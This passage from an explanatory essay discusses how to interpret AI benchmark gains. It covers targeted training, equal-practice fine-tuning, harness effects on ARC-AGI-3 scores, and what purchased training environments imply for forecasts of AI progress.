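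**Reporting a range.** If the private test has 200 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its gain is 0.09 to 0.89, or 9 to 87 per cent of the public gain. The corrected public score could then be between 42 and 62 per cent. The true interval is probably narrower because both models attempted the same tasks, but 200 tasks are still too few to tell a mostly general gain from a mostly specific one. With 2,000 tasks, the interval would be about 35 to 60 per cent of the public gain.

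### What the comparison assumes

The comparison assumes that an equal improvement in skill moves both tests by the same amount in log-odds. Psychologists who design exams use a formula that shows when this is true:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how strongly success depends on ability. If ability rises by Δ, the log-odds rise by aΔ. The difficulty b drops out, so the two tests needn't be equally hard. But a remains. If it were 0.48 on the private test and 1 on the public one, the example would give the same 48 per cent without any targeting.

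Some evidence suggests that tests differ in this way. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fitted the formula to the results of 102 language models, and it worked better with a separate ability scale for each benchmark than with one scale for all. The formula also describes single questions. Scores rise more slowly with ability on a test that mixes very easy and very hard questions than on one whose questions are all of similar difficulty.

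A reader can partly check the assumption with older models released before anyone sold practice material. Suppose those models' private scores rose by 0.8 in log-odds for every 1.0 rise in their public scores. The new model's private score should then have risen by 0.82. It rose by 0.49, so the general part of the gain is 60 per cent rather than 48 per cent.

The two tests must also cover the same skill and use the same scoring rule, and nobody can have trained for the private one. Even then, the 48 per cent ratio shows how general the gain is, not what share of it came from better algorithms or more compute. Part of the private gain may have come from purchased tasks, which can raise scores on tests they don't resemble, as they did in Surge AI's runs.

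### Giving every model the same practice

Testers can also equalise the models' preparation before a test instead of correcting for differences afterwards, as Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2024. Newer models had been outscoring older ones that used similar amounts of training compute, but the gap disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific examples before testing it. The most likely explanation is that the newer models had already been trained on similar tasks. Anyone using a newer model as released benefits from that training, but a little fine-tuning could give an older model the same advantage.

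Wang and Heckel (2026) report in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that later work by Zhang and colleagues found equal training also makes rankings more consistent between related benchmarks. Suitable training examples are hard to find. The set that comes with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, consists largely of reading comprehension. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model separately on four sets of 1,000 examples, its score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the set.

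Wang and Heckel therefore developed a version that needs only one solved example. The model first trains by RL on that example, which teaches it the format. It then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times, and training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. Training never uses the reference answers to those questions. To check that the model wasn't simply adapting to particular questions, they trained on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half, and the two scores were nearly the same.

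They applied this to a mathematics model from Alibaba with 7 billion weights and to several versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. Those versions had reportedly beaten the original by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost vanished after equal practice. One exception was a version trained to imitate DeepSeek's much stronger R1. This suggests that imitation had taught it something that brief practice could not.

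Some of the 27 points may not be due to training, because the scores before training came from different groups' papers and may reflect different test settings. The models were also small, and most of the tests were in mathematics, where answers are short enough to compare. Rewarding the most common answer wouldn't work for a spreadsheet or a legal memo, since no two attempts would match exactly.

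The main obstacle to giving commercial models the same training is access to their weights. Training changes the weights, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't give outsiders the weights of their leading models. A tester can put the same worked examples in every model's prompt, but a few examples can't replace thousands of rollouts. Laboratories could agree to train on a common set of tasks and let an outsider test the results. Barber and Denain found that some laboratories prefer imitation where others use RL, so the same tasks could prepare two models quite differently unless the laboratories also agreed on a training method.

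### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal. According to the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely. Four leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent at launch. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in the standard harness and 100 per cent in an adapted one.

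These percentages are not shares of games solved. A model's score on a level is

(h/a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and a is the number the model took, with a cap for unusually fast play. A model that finished every level in twice as many actions as people would score 25 per cent. The log-odds comparison in the spreadsheet example is meant for success rates, so it doesn't suit these scores.

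Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses but discards its private reasoning after each move. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features designed by the model's developer to keep the reasoning and condense long histories into summaries. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with no change to the model. The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

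| Model | Released or tested | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The score to compare with March's is therefore 70.3 per cent, not 100. Even that comparison depends on the compute budget, because GPT-6 Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. In the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting.

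The harness doesn't explain most of the rise, though. With both memory features on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on harder, private ones in September. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, reports 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.2 per cent. That result seems to contradict this, but it is hard to interpret without knowing which games it covers, since the Foundation has shown that software replaying human moves can score 100 per cent on the public ones.

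The Foundation believes that leading models had trained on large numbers of tasks like those in its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not their developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours, though the prompt had not said which number stood for which colour. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. The Foundation therefore made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the 25 public ones. This protects against a model that has learned the public games, but less well against one that has practised on thousands of varied games with the same grid and controls. Models can now build such games for a few dollars each. OpenAI's training summary is too general to show whether Astra had such practice.

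Astra may not have needed much additional training to make its gain. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.6 per cent on the public leaderboard of the Foundation's annual competition, using an open Alibaba model on a single graphics card. The system did not train the model's weights on the test games. Its agents tried short bursts of actions and kept files of the rules they had confirmed or ruled out. This shows how much good record-keeping can add to a model far cheaper than Astra. However, Frieder designed the system for this benchmark, and one of the entries used weights from further RL.

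The third step can't be completed because no comparable test has scores for both the March and November models. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ends, but there is no earlier score for comparison. So nobody can say whether half of the gain or nearly all of it would carry over to an unfamiliar task in another format.

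The result still supports the conclusion that leading models can work out the rules of games they have never seen, because memorised solutions can't explain success on private games. In the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI on this kind of efficiency. But the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most jobs. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and said the key question was how robust the ability is. The scores also can't show how much purchased or synthetic practice contributed.

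### Whether task-by-task teaching means a longer wait

Some people have based forecasts on the purchases of expert examples and environments. Millidge wrote in 2025 that the effort going into them had made him lean slightly towards a later arrival of AI that can do whatever people can. He compared this effort to the expert systems of earlier decades, whose builders paid specialists to help turn their knowledge into rules. Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models will soon learn on the job, paying a whole supply chain to teach them web browsers and Excel in advance is pointless, and that if they won't, human-level AI isn't close.

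The argument has three premises:

1. Developers teach models important skills one at a time, with tasks made for the purpose.
2. A model that could learn new work as people do wouldn't need this.
3. Teaching every skill separately would cost too much and take too long to produce human-level AI.

If all three are true, such AI needs a general ability to learn that current models lack, and it is further away than benchmark scores suggest.

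The vendors' catalogues support the first premise, at least for office work and coding. In the spring of 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* went further and argued that models could automate a field only if they already had enough knowledge of it and could get exact feedback on their answers, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way. GPT-6 Astra's success that September counts against the strongest form of that claim, because Astra had to learn each game's rules by playing, though it may have practised the general skill of doing so.

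Defenders of faster timelines also reply that the gains transfer, so developers don't have to teach every skill separately. Mehta and colleagues made this case for CoreCraft. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that developers can tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't help with real work. He thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical about fast progress, because models generalise to some extent, though he wishes he could be more precise.

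The second premise is the weakest. Medical students need years of training even though they are capable of learning. A laboratory can also teach a skill once and sell it in every copy of the model, whereas each customer would have to put up with delays and mistakes while a model learned on the job, so buying a thousand Excel tasks would make sense even for a model that could learn Excel by itself in a week. Patel's dilemma leaves out this middle case. Spending on teaching is therefore weak evidence of how well models learn. A better measure would be the number of tasks each new generation needs to reach a given standard in an unfamiliar field. Applied Compute observed that larger models improve faster on new tasks, which is slight evidence that this number is falling.

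Replies to the third premise concern cost. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research put OpenAI's 2025 spending at about $30 billion, so a twentieth of a large laboratory's budget could exceed $1 billion. That would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000. The US government's list of occupations contains fewer than 19,000 tasks, so $1 billion would buy more than 50 of the $1,000 environments for each task. This doesn't settle the matter, because a task label such as "advise clients" covers many situations, and much of the work is hard to grade at any price.

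Models can also increasingly make the material themselves. In 2025 Greenblatt guessed that they might be able to build high-quality environments mostly on their own in about three years. He expected any resulting speed-up to come gradually, because models would help people make mediocre environments long before they could make excellent ones alone. By autumn 2026, pipelines were producing hundreds of thousands of tasks, but their graders failed to catch many wrong numbers.

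Ho considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI that does AI research improves itself faster and faster without needing more computing power. He thinks a shortage of training compute would probably hinder this, because some of the best-known algorithms gave large gains only when developers also scaled up compute. A shortage may matter less for improvements in data, and he suggests that better RL environments alone might be enough to cause an explosion. He doesn't know how likely that is, and overall he leans against expecting an explosion.

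Greenblatt's main argument is that the existing trend already includes the effect of better environments. He was answering people who expected better environments to push progress above that trend. He expected that a substantial part of the progress in late 2024, and in 2025 up to the time he wrote, had come from developers acquiring better environments. Many advances feel like breakthroughs to the people making them, yet together they only keep progress on the existing trend. The same reasoning counts against Millidge's conclusion. Someone who extrapolates past scores has already included the effect of teaching models task by task, so learning about the purchases is not by itself a reason to expect slower progress.

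This holds only if the input keeps growing as it did before. Greenblatt himself gave a reason to doubt that earlier in 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). He thought that a shortage of useful environments was limiting RL, and that developers would soon catch up with the compute they had available. That catch-up can happen only once, so if it produced part of the rise in 2025 and 2026, a straight line through those years is too steep. He also answers this objection, arguing that a developer who gets less from environments will move the money to something nearly as good.

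### One trend, two projections

The size of the disagreement depends on how much of the trend came from purchased data. Suppose a benchmark score is 10 per cent at the end of 2026 and has been rising by 1.2 a year in log-odds, with 0.8 coming from compute and better methods and 0.4 from purchased tasks and environments. Spending on tasks and environments has tripled every year, and so has the total stock of them, because old tasks remain usable. Each tripling of the stock adds 0.4. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the split for a frontier model.

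In the first projection, spending keeps tripling. In the second, it stays at its 2026 level. The developer still buys new tasks every year, but they add less and less in proportion to what it already has. If spending in 2026 counts as 1, the stock at the end of that year is

1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5

and it then grows to 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. It takes three years to triple instead of one, so data adds 0.4 over the whole period instead of 1.2.

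| End of year | Spending keeps tripling | Spending levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 27% | 23% |
| 2028 | 55% | 43% |
| 2029 | 80% | 65% |

The second line reaches 80 per cent about 11 months after the first, a delay that matters much more for planning next year's hiring than for forecasting the next decade.

Other assumptions widen or narrow the gap between the two projections. If data accounts for 0.8 of the yearly 1.2, the second projection reaches only 45 per cent in 2029. With the original split, it reaches 55 per cent if tasks become too easy within a year and only new purchases count. The slowdown would be worse still if extra compute did little without new tasks to practise on. But models might keep the stock growing while spending on experts stays flat, and developers might shift the money elsewhere, as Greenblatt expects. Either would move the second projection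 closer to the first.

Spending on data has room to grow for some years because it is probably still well below a fifth of what laboratories spend on research compute. But it can't triple every year indefinitely. If it started at 10 per cent of compute spending and tripled annually, it would overtake compute spending in about six years, even if compute spending doubled every year. A forecaster who extends a benchmark trend to 2035 is therefore assuming either that spending on data can level off without slowing the trend much or that models will take over producing the data.

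Both projections are for benchmark scores, which may be rising faster than performance at work. If only 48 per cent of each year's gain carries over to an untargeted test of the same skill, as in the spreadsheet example, scores on that test, also starting at 10 per cent, would reach 38 per cent in 2029 on the first projection and 30 per cent on the second. In this example, correcting for targeting changes the forecast more than the assumption about spending does.

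### Choosing the question before the score

People use benchmark scores for several purposes, and they don't all need the same correction.

| Use | Question to answer | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present usefulness | Will the model do this work in the software I'd use? | A trial on one's own tasks, in that software |
| Comparing laboratories | Would the ranking hold if every model had the same preparation? | Private tests, one harness, equal practice where possible |
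| Future pace | What produced the gain, and can that input keep growing? | Spending on data and compute, and gains on untargeted tests |

A company choosing a model for its accounts department has no reason to care whether the model's skill came from a better algorithm or from purchased training tasks. If those tasks resemble the company's own work, a targeted score may even be a better guide than an untargeted one. The company should also prefer scores from the harness it will use. OpenAI's products keep the model's reasoning and condense long histories, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to customers of those products than its 70.3 per cent, though puzzle games may have little relevance to their work.

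The choice of harness can change which laboratory's model scores higher. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by 2 when each model uses its developer's own memory features. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, told The Decoder that general-purpose settings are fair if they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for the test. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but accepts it as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported. ARC Prize now reports both scores, which at least lets readers see that the ranking depends on the harness.

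A forecaster needs to know how a laboratory achieved a benchmark gain, which the scores don't show. Two laboratories could each gain 10 points in a year, one by doubling its purchases of expert-written tasks and the other by finding a training method that gets more from the tasks it already has. A customer could treat the two models as equals, but the laboratories would need different things to repeat their gains. The first would have to keep increasing its purchases, while the second would need another discovery, and its rivals might soon copy the method it had already found.
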